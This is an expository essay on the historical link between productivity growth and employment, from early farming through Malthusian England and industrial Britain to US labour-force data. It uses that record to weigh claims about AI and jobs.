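# Long-run productivity growth and employment: the record since the agricultural and industrial revolutions and what it implies for AI

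## The claim and the quantities it rests on

Labour productivity is an economy's inflation-adjusted output per worker or per hour of work. It has risen many times over since industrialisation began in the late eighteenth century. Machines took over most of the spinning, ploughing, harvesting and calculating that people once did, yet far more people have jobs today than in 1800. Many economists, investors and officials conclude from this long rise in both productivity and employment that automation does not destroy work overall.

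The lesson now comes up mostly in arguments about AI. In May 2026 the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* that the net result of handing so much effort to machines is that "the economy and labor market have only gotten bigger". The firm invests in AI companies, so its essay is more useful as an example of the claim than as evidence for it. Barr (2026), a governor of the US central bank, made the claim more cautiously in February. He told business economists in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that innovation has in the longer run brought gains that tend to support a healthy labour market. In the same speech he described a possible "jobless boom", in which AI spreads so fast that much of the population becomes essentially unemployable.

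The worry that machines will take people's work is about as old as the factory. In the early nineteenth century the Luddites, English textile artisans, smashed some of the machines that threatened their trade, and in 1821 the economist David Ricardo conceded that machinery could injure workers. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes forecast a 15-hour working week. In February 1961 TIME magazine ran a story on "The Automation Jobless". Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, quotes its main fear, that the new industries would hire too few people, especially unskilled people, to make up for the factory jobs that machines had eliminated. The economist Robert Heilbroner, quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013), went further and warned that machines would gradually make human labour itself redundant. In August 1964 Congress created the National Commission on Technology,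 Automation, and Economic Progress to study the question. Its February 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, contains the verdict that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", which defenders of automation have repeated ever since.

People who repeat the verdict usually leave out its condition. The commissioners wrote that government had a continuous obligation to keep purchasing power growing as fast as the capacity to produce; otherwise the gains from technology would be wasted in idle factories and unemployment. They blamed the high unemployment after 1953 on weak demand, citing as evidence its fall from 5.4 per cent to about 4 after tax cuts began in 1964. They looked only ten years ahead, as Congress had asked, and recommended an income floor for families and public jobs for people whom no one else would hire. Half a century later, Conversable Economist's *Automation and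 Job Loss* (2014) judged that the verdict had proved true for the 1960s and that economists disagreed about whether it would stay true.

### Three versions of the claim

"Employment has risen with productivity" can mean three different things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The headcount version of the claim is that the total number of people in work rose while productivity rose. Checking it requires only counts of workers, or estimates for the centuries before anyone counted. Nobody seriously disputes it for the industrial era. But it is a weak claim, because population also rose, so the number of people in work could have grown even if the share with work fell.

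The share version of the claim is that the fraction of people in work did not fall. Calculating that fraction means dividing the number of workers by a population, which requires deciding who belongs in that population and what counts as work. Autor reports that in the United States the ratio rose over the twentieth century, even as women moved from the home into the job market, and that unemployment shows no long-run increase. Women's move into the job market shows that the economy provided paid jobs for a great many more people. But women who left unpaid housework for offices were already working, so part of the rise reflects a change in who was paid.

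The causal version of the claim is that productivity growth made employment grow. Showing that both rose together cannot establish this. Testing it requires estimating what employment would have been with slower productivity growth, by comparing industries, regions, countries or periods that differ in little else. The American economist Baker (2026), in *On the Money*, offers one such period: US productivity grew by roughly 3 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973, without mass unemployment and with rapid wage gains. He credits the institutions of the time for the way the gains spread. The episode is therefore good evidence that fast productivity growth need not reduce employment, but much weaker evidence that it increases it.

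Supporters of the causal version have a mechanism. *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that the savings from higher productivity return to the economy as higher wages, higher profits and lower prices, and that people spend the gains on things other people make. It adds that most scholarly studies find no net negative effect of productivity on employment, but that finding leaves open whether productivity added any jobs.

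Textbook economics explains the headcount differently. In the long run, the number of jobs depends roughly on how many people want to work, according to *Examining the “Lump of Labor” Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020), a teaching essay from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. If wages are too high for employers to hire all of these people, either wages fall or technology raises productivity until employers want to hire them. On this view, employment grew mainly because population grew, while productivity determined wages. Productivity may also have raised employment indirectly, since farms that produce more food can feed more people, but this does not imply that each labour-saving machine creates more jobs than it removes.

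### What the terms measure

Output per worker and output per hour both measure labour productivity, but they grow at different rates when working hours change. If output per hour doubles while the working year shrinks by a quarter, output per worker rises by half. The 1966 commissioners used output per hour, which they defined as the final goods and services produced in a year divided by the hours worked in it. They cautioned that it does not measure technical progress alone, since it also depends on the education, skill and health of workers and on the equipment they use.

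Total factor productivity, or TFP, is an attempt to isolate the part that more inputs do not explain. Economists weight the growth of each input by its share of national income and subtract the result from the growth of output:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour share × growth of labour) − (share of capital and land × growth of capital and land)

Suppose output grows by 3 per cent a year, hours worked by 1 per cent, and capital and land together by 4 per cent, and that workers receive two-thirds of income. TFP growth is 3 − 0.67 − 1.33, or 1 per cent. Output per hour grows by 2 per cent, half from more capital and land per hour worked and half from TFP. For questions about jobs, labour productivity is the more direct measure, because it measures how much work each unit of output takes, whatever causes that amount to change.

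Employment is the number of people in work, including the self-employed, who are important in any century when most people farmed. The employment-to-population ratio divides that number by either the whole population or the working-age population. A country with more children or pensioners has a lower ratio on the whole-population measure, even if every working-age adult has a job. The labour force is everyone in work plus everyone without a job who is looking for one. Participation is the labour force as a share of the working-age population, and the unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without a job.

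The unemployment rate can miss a large fall in employment. If 624 of 1,000 working-age people have jobs and 26 are looking, the unemployment rate is 4 per cent and the employment-to-population ratio is 62.4 per cent. If 100 of the workers then lose their jobs and stop looking, the unemployment rate rises only to 4.7 per cent, while the ratio falls to 52.4 per cent. The later stage of Barr's jobless boom follows this pattern, with participation declining over time after widespread unemployment.

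A person can have a job and gain nothing from growth, so pay has to be measured separately. The real wage is pay adjusted for the prices of what workers buy. The labour share is the part of national or industry income that goes to workers. If the same price index is used for wages and output, the hourly real wage equals output per hour multiplied by the labour share. So if output per hour rises by half while the labour share falls from 60 to 40 per cent, the real wage does not change. Every worker could keep a job through such a change, and all three versions of the claim could still be true.

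### The identity

Four quantities multiply to give an economy's output:

output = population × (workers / population) × (hours / worker) × (output / hour)

The denominators cancel, so the equation holds for any country in any year. In an invented country, output grows 20-fold over two centuries and output per worker grows 8-fold, so employment must grow 20 / 8 = 2.5-fold. Whether people are more or less likely to have a job than before depends on how much the population grew, and the last two columns show two possible outcomes.

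| | Start | End, if population grows 2.5-fold | End, if population grows 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 million | 25 million | 40 million |
| People in work | 4 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Share of population in work | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| Hours per worker per year | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Output per hour (units) | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Total output (units) | 12 billion | 240 billion | 240 billion |

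Both endings satisfy the headcount version, with 2.5 times as many people in work, but the share of people in work is unchanged in one and has fallen by more than a third in the other. The working year also halved, so output per hour had to rise 16-fold to give an 8-fold rise in output per worker. Had hours stayed at 3,000 a year, the same output at the same hourly productivity would have needed only 5 million workers. Hours respond to policy and to what people want, and Baker (2026), in *Big insight for the AI will take all the jobs gang*, reminds forecasters of mass job loss that hours are not fixed.

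For small yearly changes, output growth is roughly the sum of the growth rates of the four terms. The 1966 commission used the identity in this form to explain American unemployment. It wrote that the unemployment rate falls only when output grows faster than the sum of labour-force growth and productivity growth, less any decline in hours. Output grew by 5.2 per cent a year from 1947 to 1953 but by only 2.4 per cent a year from 1953 to 1960, just as labour-force growth rose from about 1 per cent to 1.5, and unemployment rose. After 1960 output growth averaged slightly more than 4.5 per cent, and by the end of 1965 unemployment had fallen from 5.6 to 4.1 per cent. Because the identity holds whatever the causes, the commission needed a further argument, about tax cuts and demand, to conclude that slow spending, rather than rapid technological change, had raised unemployment.

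### The lump of labour

People who make the claim often accuse their opponents of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does is lost to people. The St. Louis Fed uses a circular flow to explain why this belief is false. Newcomers to the job market spend their wages, and that spending creates demand for other workers. Its historical example is American farming, whose share of the workforce fell from 41 per cent in 1900 to 2 per cent in 2000 without any fall in total employment.

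The circular-flow argument fits new workers better than new machines. An immigrant supplies labour and spends a wage, whereas a machine supplies something like labour but the income goes to its owner, or to customers through lower prices. This creates jobs only if the owner or customers spend the money on things that other people make.

Walker, in *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing*, traces the phrase "lump of labour" to David Schloss, who was writing in 1891 about piece-work and workmen who held back so that the work would go round. Schloss said his point had nothing to do with the length of the working day, and he sympathised with the campaign for an eight-hour day. Later economists used the phrase against people who wanted shorter hours to relieve unemployment, although those campaigners repeatedly denied believing in a fixed amount of work. Walker favours work-sharing himself,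 but he is right that anyone who makes the accusation needs evidence that the accused holds the belief.

Some people who expect machines to reduce employment do not commit the lump-of-labour fallacy, the assumption that the amount of work is fixed. Suppose an economy needs 100 million hours of work a year, all done by people, and growth triples this to 300 million hours, measured by the time people would need to do the work. If machines do half of it, people work 150 million hours and employment has probably grown, but if machines do nine-tenths, people work only 30 million hours, down from 100 million. Refuting the fallacy therefore shows that employment can grow as machines spread, but whether it does depends on how much of the extra work goes to people.

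The British economist Daniel Susskind calls neglecting this step the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy". In his example, reported in the human-resources magazine HRM, satellite navigation makes human drivers better today and will make driverless cars more efficient later. In *A World Without Work*, Susskind (2026) writes that machines substitute for people at some tasks and raise the demand for people at others, so the demand for human work rises or falls depending on which effect is larger. Susskind (2025) argues that in past scares people tended to misjudge which would be larger. *Four scenarios of job reducing AI* describes another way that jobs could be lost, even if demand for goods remains plentiful. AI may make better use of scarce things that workers need, such as a farmer's land, tractor and seeds.

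Autor, an optimist in this debate, accepts that there is "no fundamental economic law" guaranteeing that every adult can earn a living. In a talk summarised in *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek agrees, calling job creation an empirical regularity from a time when human labour was the bottleneck in production. That regularity may not hold if the mechanisms that produced it change.

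Five mechanisms largely explain why employment grew even as productivity rose. Population growth added both workers and customers, and it accounts for much of the rise in employment. Shorter hours turned part of the gain in output per hour into leisure, so output per worker rose by less. Sometimes lower prices increased sales so much that an industry needed more workers, even though each one produced more. When buyers had enough of a product, they spent the savings from its lower price on other goods and services, and workers moved to the industries that supplied them. New kinds of work also appeared, in tasks that machines could not yet do.

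## How output per worker rose, from the first farms to today

Output per worker has grown steadily for only about four centuries, and fast for less than two. People had invented farming, the wheel, iron tools and the watermill long before that, yet the average person in 1500 probably lived little better than one in the year 1. Until about 1600, better techniques mostly led to larger populations rather than higher living standards.

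### The first farms

People began to cultivate cereals about 12,000 years ago. According to the 2024 review *Spread of the cycles*, farming started independently in at least six to ten places and then spread to many cultures, though not all. The switch from hunting and gathering to farming, which archaeologists call the Neolithic revolution, probably lowered output per hour of work.

Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, compared the calories that foragers and farmers get for an hour's work, using records of recent foraging peoples and of farmers with hand tools and plenty of land. He counted the hours spent clearing, planting and harvesting, as well as husking and grinding, which can be half the total. After subtracting the grain that farmers must keep as seed and the tenth or so that they lose in storage, he found that cultivation returned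 about 1,040 kilocalories an hour and foraging about 1,660. Adjusting for the risk of living on one or two crops and for the months between planting and eating lowered cultivation's return a little further, to just under three-fifths of foraging's.

Modern peoples are an imperfect stand-in for people who lived 10,000 years ago, and Bowles had data on only a few foraging groups, whose returns varied widely. But most of the biases he could identify favour farming. The farmers in his records had metal tools and grain improved over millennia, while the foragers lived on the poor land that farmers had left them. Early farmers did have more land to choose from, and he raised all the farming figures by 8 per cent to allow for this. The foragers' true advantage over the first farmers may therefore have been larger than he estimated.

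A little farming can be worthwhile even when farming as a whole is not, because a forager who plants a small plot gives up only the least rewarding hours of foraging. As a region's population grows, each extra hour of foraging brings in less food, whereas early farmers could clear new land and get about the same return as before. *Spread of the cycles* describes a critical population density at which some farming becomes worthwhile, and some groups went back to foraging when conditions changed. Bowles suggests that once a few groups depended on crops, they outgrew their neighbours. Settled parents could raise children more easily, and groups with grain and livestock to defend had reason to arm themselves.

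Farming raised output per hectare, which fed a population boom, but people's health often got worse. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) summarises skeletal evidence of smaller bodies and more signs of stress and infection in some regions, but much milder changes in others. Early farmers may also have worked longer hours.

### The Malthusian economy

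Economists now explain this pattern with a process that Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, described in 1798. In a Malthusian economy, a better way to farm raises output per person at first, and better-fed families raise more surviving children. The children grow up and share the same land, so each has less of it to work and produces less. Population grows until output per person is back at its old level.

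A standard production function makes the size of the effect explicit:

Y = A · T^a · L^(1−a)

Here Y is output, T is land, L is the number of people working it, and A is the level of technique, or TFP. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, measures how much land matters. Dividing both sides by L gives output per person, A · (T/L)^a, which rises with better technique and with more land per person. Now let y be the output per person at which births just replace deaths. Setting output per person equal to y and solving for L gives the population that the land can hold:

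L = T · (A/y)^(1/a)

With a = 0.5, the exponent 1/a is 2, so a 10 per cent gain in technique raises population by 21 per cent (1.1² = 1.21). The table shows how such a gain affects 100 people on 100 hectares, with output per person starting at 1.

| Stage | People | Hectares per person | Output per person | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Technique improves by 10% | 100 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 110 |
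| Population has grown by 10% | 110 | 0.91 | 1.05 | 115 |
| Population stops growing | 121 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 121 |

In farming societies before industrialization, productivity growth raised employment because better techniques kept more children alive to become workers. Those workers farmed smaller plots and ended up no richer than their great-grandparents.

In the model in Ashraf and Galor's *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011), parents spend a fixed share of their income on children. If that share is a quarter and raising a child takes 5 units of output, a parent who earns 20 units raises exactly one child. Each child in the model has a single parent, so the population stays level. This fixes y at 20, the output needed to raise a child divided by the share of income that parents spend on children. Technique does not appear in that fraction, so no invention can change y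 permanently. Ashraf and Galor put A inside the land term of their production function, so that population rises in proportion to A. This only scales technique differently, and the 21 per cent example comes out the same.

The result assumes that higher income leads to more surviving children, and that land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the last. Both assumptions eventually failed. Rich families stopped having more children than poor ones in the late nineteenth century, and coal had made land less of a constraint well before that.

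### A test across countries

Ashraf and Galor tested Malthus's theory on countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. If it was right, places with better techniques or better land should have had denser populations without being richer.

Nobody measured technology in 1500, and causation could run from population to technology, since a dense population may produce more inventors. Ashraf and Galor therefore used the number of years since each country's people took up farming as a proxy for technology. They reasoned that an early start gave a society longer to develop writing, metalworking and transport, and archaeological ratings of technology supported this. As a further check, they predicted when farming began from the number of wild plant and animal species in the region that people could have domesticated, which later population growth could not have affected.

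Across 147 countries in 1500, a farming history 1 per cent longer went with a population 1.1 per cent denser. The estimate based on wild species, for 96 countries, was 2.1 per cent. The most important comparison covers only the 31 countries with both population and income figures, because income figures are much scarcer. Among these countries, a 1 per cent longer farming history went with 1.34 per cent more people per square kilometre but only 0.16 per cent more income per person. Land that was 1 per cent better went with 0.58 per cent more people per square kilometre and 0.04 per cent more income per person. Neither income effect was distinguishable from zero.

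The estimated income effect of 0.16 has a margin of error from slightly below zero to about 0.4, so this sample of 31 countries does not prove that the effect was zero. There is firmer evidence that density responded several times more strongly than income did. That result held in all three years and in comparisons of changes over time within countries.

The population data are the weak point. They come from the *Atlas of World Population History* (McEvedy and Jones, 1978). Guinnane (2021) argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that, for most countries, the atlas's figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged some guesswork themselves, writing, "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." Lacking data for Afghanistan, they assumed its population was half of Iran's in every year before 1900.

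Guinnane's most damaging criticism is that the evidence may be circular, because McEvedy and Jones often inferred a place's population from the kind of economy they thought it had. If they assumed that old farming societies were dense, a statistical link between early farming and density partly reflects that assumption. Some of the countries are also not separate observations, because the atlas gives many figures only for large regions, which Ashraf and Galor split into modern countries by assuming equal density throughout each region. When Guinnane dropped these countries, the link with density remained statistically significant but its size changed dramatically. The test therefore supports the direction of the Malthusian prediction, but its numerical estimates deserve little weight.

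### When English productivity began to grow

England has much better records, including wages and population estimates that go back to the thirteenth century. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) used them in *When Did Growth Begin?* to estimate TFP from 1250 to 1870. They had no reliable output figures, so they inferred TFP from the relationship between wages and the number of workers.

When land is fixed, adding workers lowers pay. Plague halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. Then the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so techniques had not improved in between, or the same number of workers would have earned more. After that, England had more people at higher wages than the earlier relationship between population and wages would have predicted.

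In symbols, the relationship is:

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log workers

To estimate α, the rate at which extra workers push pay down, Bouscasse and colleagues used the Black Death of 1348, which killed people for reasons unrelated to wages. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because the Statute of Labourers of 1351 had tried to hold pay at its old level. They estimated α at 0.70, which means that a 10 per cent fall in population raises wages by nearly 8 per cent. Given this estimate, they treat any change in wages that the number of workers does not explain as a change in productivity. They measure wages as the daily pay of unskilled building workers, adjusted for prices.

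Bouscasse and colleagues found that total factor productivity (TFP) in England did not grow before 1600, then grew 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. Output per worker can behave quite differently from TFP. Growth of 2 per cent a decade for two centuries adds up to nearly 50 per cent, which by their estimates for land and capital would alone have raised wages by about two-thirds. But England's population roughly doubled over the same period, which alone would have cut wages by nearly two-fifths. Together, the two effects leave wages in 1800 about 3 per cent higher than in 1600. Bouscasse and colleagues also blame population growth for Engels' Pause, the decades of early industrialisation when British wages stagnated, whereas Friedrich Engels blamed the owners of capital for taking the gains.

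The estimated start date for productivity growth is fairly robust. Using other wage series, other population data or another way of estimating α gives a similar path, and 1600 is always the most likely decade. But the simplest model gives only a 60 per cent probability that growth began before 1640, and 73 per cent that it began before 1680. The estimate of zero growth before 1600 is also approximate. World population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply productivity growth of perhaps 0.4 per cent a decade, which is within the margin of error.

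The figure for 1810 to 1860 depends much more on how they built the model. In the main version, the weight of land in production falls after 1760, from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860. If they hold that weight constant, productivity growth after 1800 is 16 per cent a decade instead of 5. Neither figure is simply wrong. The larger one includes the shift from land to coal as productivity growth, while the main version treats that shift as a change in the structure of the economy. Working time makes a smaller difference. If the English worked many more days a year after 1600, as some historians think, the rates rise to 3 and 6 per cent a decade.

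The method also assumes that employers paid workers what they added to output. Steady underpayment would not distort the estimates of growth, but if labour markets slowly became freer, the resulting rise in pay would look like productivity growth. TFP is also a residual, so it includes the effects of everything outside the model, including institutions, foreign trade and colonial exploitation as well as technology.

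Not all economic historians accept this result. Gregory Clark, whose wage data Bouscasse and colleagues use, had estimated productivity from the prices of land, labour and capital and found it no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 96 per cent higher in 1850 than in 1500. Part of the gap comes from an error in Clark's better-known series that produced a false drop between 1540 and 1550. Stephen Broadberry and co-authors differ in the other direction, estimating that British output per person grew slowly but steadily from 1270.

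If productivity rose by a third between 1600 and 1680, as these estimates imply, the Glorious Revolution of 1688 could not have started the growth, though it may have helped it along. One well-known account credits the revolution because it gave Parliament more power over the Crown and made property more secure. Possible causes closer to 1600 include Henry VIII's sale of monastic land, the spread of printing and literacy, and overseas trade, which probably helped London grow from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670.

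Bouscasse and colleagues also found that population responded only weakly to income. A doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. After a plague, the population took between 116 and 354 years to recover half of its losses, depending on the version of the model. So the Malthusian mechanism was real, but slow enough that steady progress could keep wages up for a long time. In their model, productivity growth of 3 per cent a decade is enough to hold wages at twice the level they would reach with no growth. Wages fall back to the old level only if techniques stop improving. The Malthusian mechanism is therefore compatible with the prosperous centuries of ancient Rome, Song China and the Dutch golden age, which critics have often used as evidence against Malthus.

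### English farms and English coal

Historians use "agricultural revolution" for two events some 10,000 years apart. The Neolithic revolution replaced foraging with farming, which produced more food per hectare but probably took more work per meal. In the British agricultural revolution, from roughly 1600 to 1850, landowners enclosed common fields and merged small holdings. Farmers drained wet land, bred better animals, and planted clover and turnips instead of leaving fields fallow. These changes raised output per hectare and per farm worker, so a shrinking share of the workforce could feed a growing population.

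Robert Allen, cited by Bouscasse and colleagues, estimated that TFP in English farming was 162 per cent higher in 1850 than in 1500, which is growth of less than 0.3 per cent a year. Output per farm worker is harder to estimate, because nobody counted farm workers reliably before the nineteenth century. Patrick Wallis and co-authors date the start of its rise to about 1600, when workers began to leave farming in large numbers. It is commonly estimated to have roughly doubled between then and the early nineteenth century, growing by about a third of one per cent a year.

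Better farming eased the land constraint, but coal eased it far more. In 1560, England and Wales got nearly nine-tenths of their energy from draught animals, human muscle and firewood, all of which need land to grow fodder, food or trees. Total energy use rose from about 65 petajoules in 1560 to 1,835 in 1850, when coal supplied 92 per cent of it. Replacing that coal with firewood would have taken more land than the country had. This is why Bouscasse and colleagues let the weight of land fall after 1760, and why population growth then lowered wages less. With land at its 1860 weight, productivity growth of 6 per cent a decade could in the long run raise wages 19-fold compared with no growth, but only fourfold with land at its pre-industrial weight.

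### Output per hour since 1760

Direct estimates of output per hour exist for the industrial era. In *Is the UK Productivity Slowdown Unprecedented?*, Crafts and Mills (2019) traced the British series from 1760 to 2018. They used the Bank of England's long-run dataset, which Nuffield College's *A Millennium of Macroeconomic Data* describes as annual back to 1270, with a single benchmark for 1086 from the Domesday Book. They fitted a smooth trend through the series, so that slumps and booms appear as departures from it. The early figures for hours are less reliable than the rest of the data. Annual estimates of hours begin only in 1856, and for earlier years researchers interpolate between a few widely spaced figures.

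The table puts their rates beside the English TFP estimates, with the time each would take to double productivity.

| Place and period | Measure | Growth | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 1600–1800 | TFP | 2% a decade | 350 |
| England, 1810–1860 | TFP | 5% a decade | 142 |
| UK, 1760–1800 | Output per hour (interpolated hours) | −0.13% a year, or about zero | never |
| UK, 1860s | Output per hour, trend | 1.7% a year | 41 |
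| UK, 1900s | Output per hour, trend | 0.9% a year | 77 |
| UK, 1960s | Output per hour, trend | 3.3% a year | 21 |
| UK, just before 2008 | Output per hour, trend | 2.3% a year | 30 |
| UK, 2008–2018 | Output per hour, actual | 0.25% a year | 278 |

Between 1760 and 1800, the decades of the spinning jenny and Watt's steam engine, total factor productivity (TFP) grew but output per hour did not. Both figures can be right, because the population was growing fast on a fixed amount of land and the new machines were still a small part of the economy. Some of the difference may also be error, because the hours are interpolated.

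Crafts and Mills measured how far productivity had fallen below its earlier trend ten years after each downturn. In 2018 the shortfall was 19.7 per cent, and the next worst was 10.9 per cent, ten years after 1971. They conjecture that the 2018 shortfall had three causes that had never before coincided in Britain: the banking crisis, uncertainty over Brexit, and the fading of the boost from computers and the internet.

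The British series rises more than tenfold between 1856 and 2018, and roughly twentyfold or more if the interpolated years back to 1760 are included. American output per hour has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year since 1890, rising about 14-fold by 2023. From 1947 to 1973 it grew by 3 per cent a year, which doubled it in a single generation. Japan and much of western Europe started the twentieth century well behind the United States but grew faster after 1945, largely by adopting methods that American firms already used, so their output per hour has risen by a larger multiple since 1890. Ashraf and Galor estimate that world income per person rose about tenfold over two centuries, after millennia of stagnation.

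Most comparisons of this kind rely on two databases. The Long Term Productivity project, which Gilbert Cette, Rémy Lecat and a co-author update every year, has data on labour productivity and total factor productivity for 23 countries, and its papers cover trends in advanced economies from 1890. The Penn World Table covers 185 countries from 1950 to 2023. Our World in Data's *Productivity* (2025) uses it to calculate output per hour in international dollars, which adjust for inflation and for differences in living costs between countries.

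### What the figures miss

Statisticians estimate growth in output per hour by subtracting inflation and the growth in hours worked from the growth in spending. An error in any of the three becomes an error in measured productivity growth.

Inflation is the hardest to measure because products change. A price index compares the cost of the same basket of goods in two years, but the 1900 basket had no antibiotics and the 1990 basket had no smartphones. Statisticians often add a new product some years after its launch, when its price may already have fallen a long way. They also have to judge how much of a higher price reflects better quality. If they overstate inflation, growth looks slower than it was.

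At 1.5 per cent a year, output per hour rises 11-fold in 160 years, and at 2 per cent it rises 24-fold. Overestimating growth by half a percentage point a year, an error that would be hard to detect in nineteenth-century data, would therefore more than double the total. The multiples since industrialisation are best read as orders of magnitude.

Free digital services cause a similar problem, because no one pays for them directly. Charles Bean's 2016 review of British economic statistics suggested that GDP growth between 2005 and 2014 could have been as much as 0.7 percentage points a year higher if the statistics had fully captured the digital economy. Crafts and Mills do not think this explains the slowdown after 2008, because the statistics were already missing digital output before the crisis. The error would have had to grow suddenly to account for much of the slowdown. Economists who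 have studied the American slowdown mostly agree that mismeasurement explains at most a small part of it.

Schools, hospitals and the police often provide services that have no market price, so statisticians in many countries have valued their output partly by what it costs to provide. If output equals cost by definition, measured productivity can hardly grow, however much treatment or teaching improves. This lowers measured growth in rich economies, where such services are a large share of output.

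GDP also leaves out unpaid work at home, such as cooking, cleaning and looking after children. When people who used to do this work for their families take jobs and buy meals and childcare, GDP counts the new output but does not subtract the housework they no longer do. Paid work can also become unpaid, as when a traveller books a flight online instead of through a travel agent. The statistics no longer include the agent's hours and do not count the traveller's, so measured output per hour rises even if the booking takes just as long. GDP misses even more for the centuries before 1800, because households produced so much of their own food, cloth and fuel.

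### How slow fast growth was

Output per hour rose gradually even in the best decades. At the trend rate of the 1860s, when steam had spread through industry and the railways, Britain needed about 17 fewer hours in every 1,000 to produce the same output than the year before. At the 1960s rate of 3.3 per cent, the fastest trend in the British record, it needed 32 fewer. Over a 40-year career, the 1860s rate doubles output per hour and the 1960s rate raises it about 3.7-fold.

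Individual technologies have raised productivity less than their reputations suggest. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who wrote the slowdown study with Mills, calculated that steam raised British productivity over a long period, but its impact never matched the peak impact of computers and communications equipment. Even at that peak, between 1996 and 2007, investment in the new equipment and efficiency gains in making it together added only about one percentage point a year to British productivity growth.

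Slow productivity growth makes it easier to move people between jobs. If careers last about 40 years, roughly 25 workers in every 1,000 retire each year. At the growth rate of the 1860s, retirements alone could in principle have offset all the hours saved by rising productivity, even if output had not grown. At the rate of the 1960s, they could have offset most of them. In practice the savings were concentrated in particular trades and towns, causing a good deal of hardship that the average doesn't show. No economy at the technological frontier has ever sustained productivity growth of, say, 10 per cent a year. At that rate output per hour would double about every seven years, and the hours needed for a fixed amount of output would fall by 9 per cent a year, more than three times as fast as people retire.

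## How many people worked, and for how long

When output per hour rises, an economy needs fewer hours of work to make the same things. It can use the freed hours to make more, shorten the working year, or leave some workers idle. Britain and the United States mostly made more. The number of people in work grew at least as fast as the population, and the average worker now works about 40 per cent fewer hours a year than in 1870.

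### Heads and population

Great Britain had about 3.5 million workers in 1760, in a population of nearly 8 million. Nobody counted them at the time, so historians start from Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's estimate of 4.8 million for 1801 and work backwards, assuming that the workforce had been growing by about 0.8 per cent a year. Even the 1801 figure is partly guesswork, because the first census asked only for rough numbers in farming, in trade and manufacturing, and in everything else. The Office for National Statistics (2026) put UK employment at 34.5 million in May to July 2026, nearly ten times the 1760 figure for Great Britain. The UK figure includes Northern Ireland, which accounts for less than 3 per cent of it.

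The American labour force grew far faster. *U. S. Labor Force Estimates and Economic Growth, 1800-1860* (Weiss 1992) put it at 1.71 million in 1800 and 11.29 million in 1860. In October 2026, 163.6 million Americans had jobs and another 7.1 million were looking for one (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026).

The table shows the labour force, which includes the unemployed, alongside the population. The British rows before 2026 use Deane and Cole's estimates. The American rows for 1900 and 1960 come from Lebergott's *Labor Force and Employment, 1800–1960* (1966).

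| Place and year | Population (millions) | Labour force (millions) | Labour force as share of whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, 1760 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 44% |
| Great Britain, 1801 | 10.5 | 4.8 | 46% |
| Great Britain, 1851 | 20.8 | 9.7 | 47% |
| Great Britain, 1901 | 37.0 | 16.7 | 45% |
| Great Britain, 1951 | 48.9 | 22.6 | 46% |
| UK, 2026 | about 70 | 36.3 | 52% |
| US, 1800 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 32% |
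| US, 1860 | 31.4 | 11.3 | 36% |
| US, 1900 | 76.2 | 29.1 | 38% |
| US, 1960 | 179.3 | 74.1 | 41% |
| US, 2000 | 281.4 | 142.6 | 51% |
| US, 2026 | about 342 | 170.7 | 50% |

The first two terms of the identity are enough to separate population growth from everything else:

labour force = population × (labour force / population)

Between 1800 and 2026 the American population grew 64-fold, and the share of Americans in the labour force rose 1.55-fold, from 32 to 50 per cent. Together these increased the labour force a hundredfold, or by 2.04 per cent a year. Population growth contributed 1.84 points of that annual rate and the rising share 0.19, so population growth accounted for nine-tenths of labour force growth.

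The remaining tenth is still a lot of people. If the ratio had stayed at its 1800 level, today's population would supply about 110 million workers instead of 171 million. In Britain the ratio explains less, because it hardly moved between 1801 and 1951.

Population growth depends partly on productivity, however. Better farms could feed more people, and jobs attracted migrants. Lebergott notes that more than 6 million immigrants entered the United States between 1880 and 1890, when it had about 50 million people, while 2 million people emigrated from Britain. Many of them crossed the Atlantic because American employers were hiring. The identity does not show how many would have come if the United States had been poorer.

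The newcomers did not crowd others out of work in any lasting way. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's chief economist, found in *Labour's Share* (2015), a speech to the Trades Union Congress, that the link between British population growth and the share of people in work was, if anything, positive. This is only a correlation, and good times can both raise employment and draw people in, but it is hard to reconcile with a fixed number of jobs, which would have made the link negative.

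### The share of people in work

Haldane reported that about half of the British population was in work in 2015, much as in the early nineteenth century, and that the share had fluctuated around a stable average in between. Deane and Cole's figures give a slightly lower share for 1801, but the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the 1801 figure, because no one had properly counted the workforce by then.

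In the United States, the share of the population in the labour force rose from over 35 per cent in 1800 to about 51 per cent in 2000, according to Carter's *Labor*, a chapter of *Historical Statistics of the United States*. The 1800 figure matches Lebergott's original estimate of 1.9 million workers. He later accepted a revision to about 1.7 million, which gives the 32 per cent in the table.

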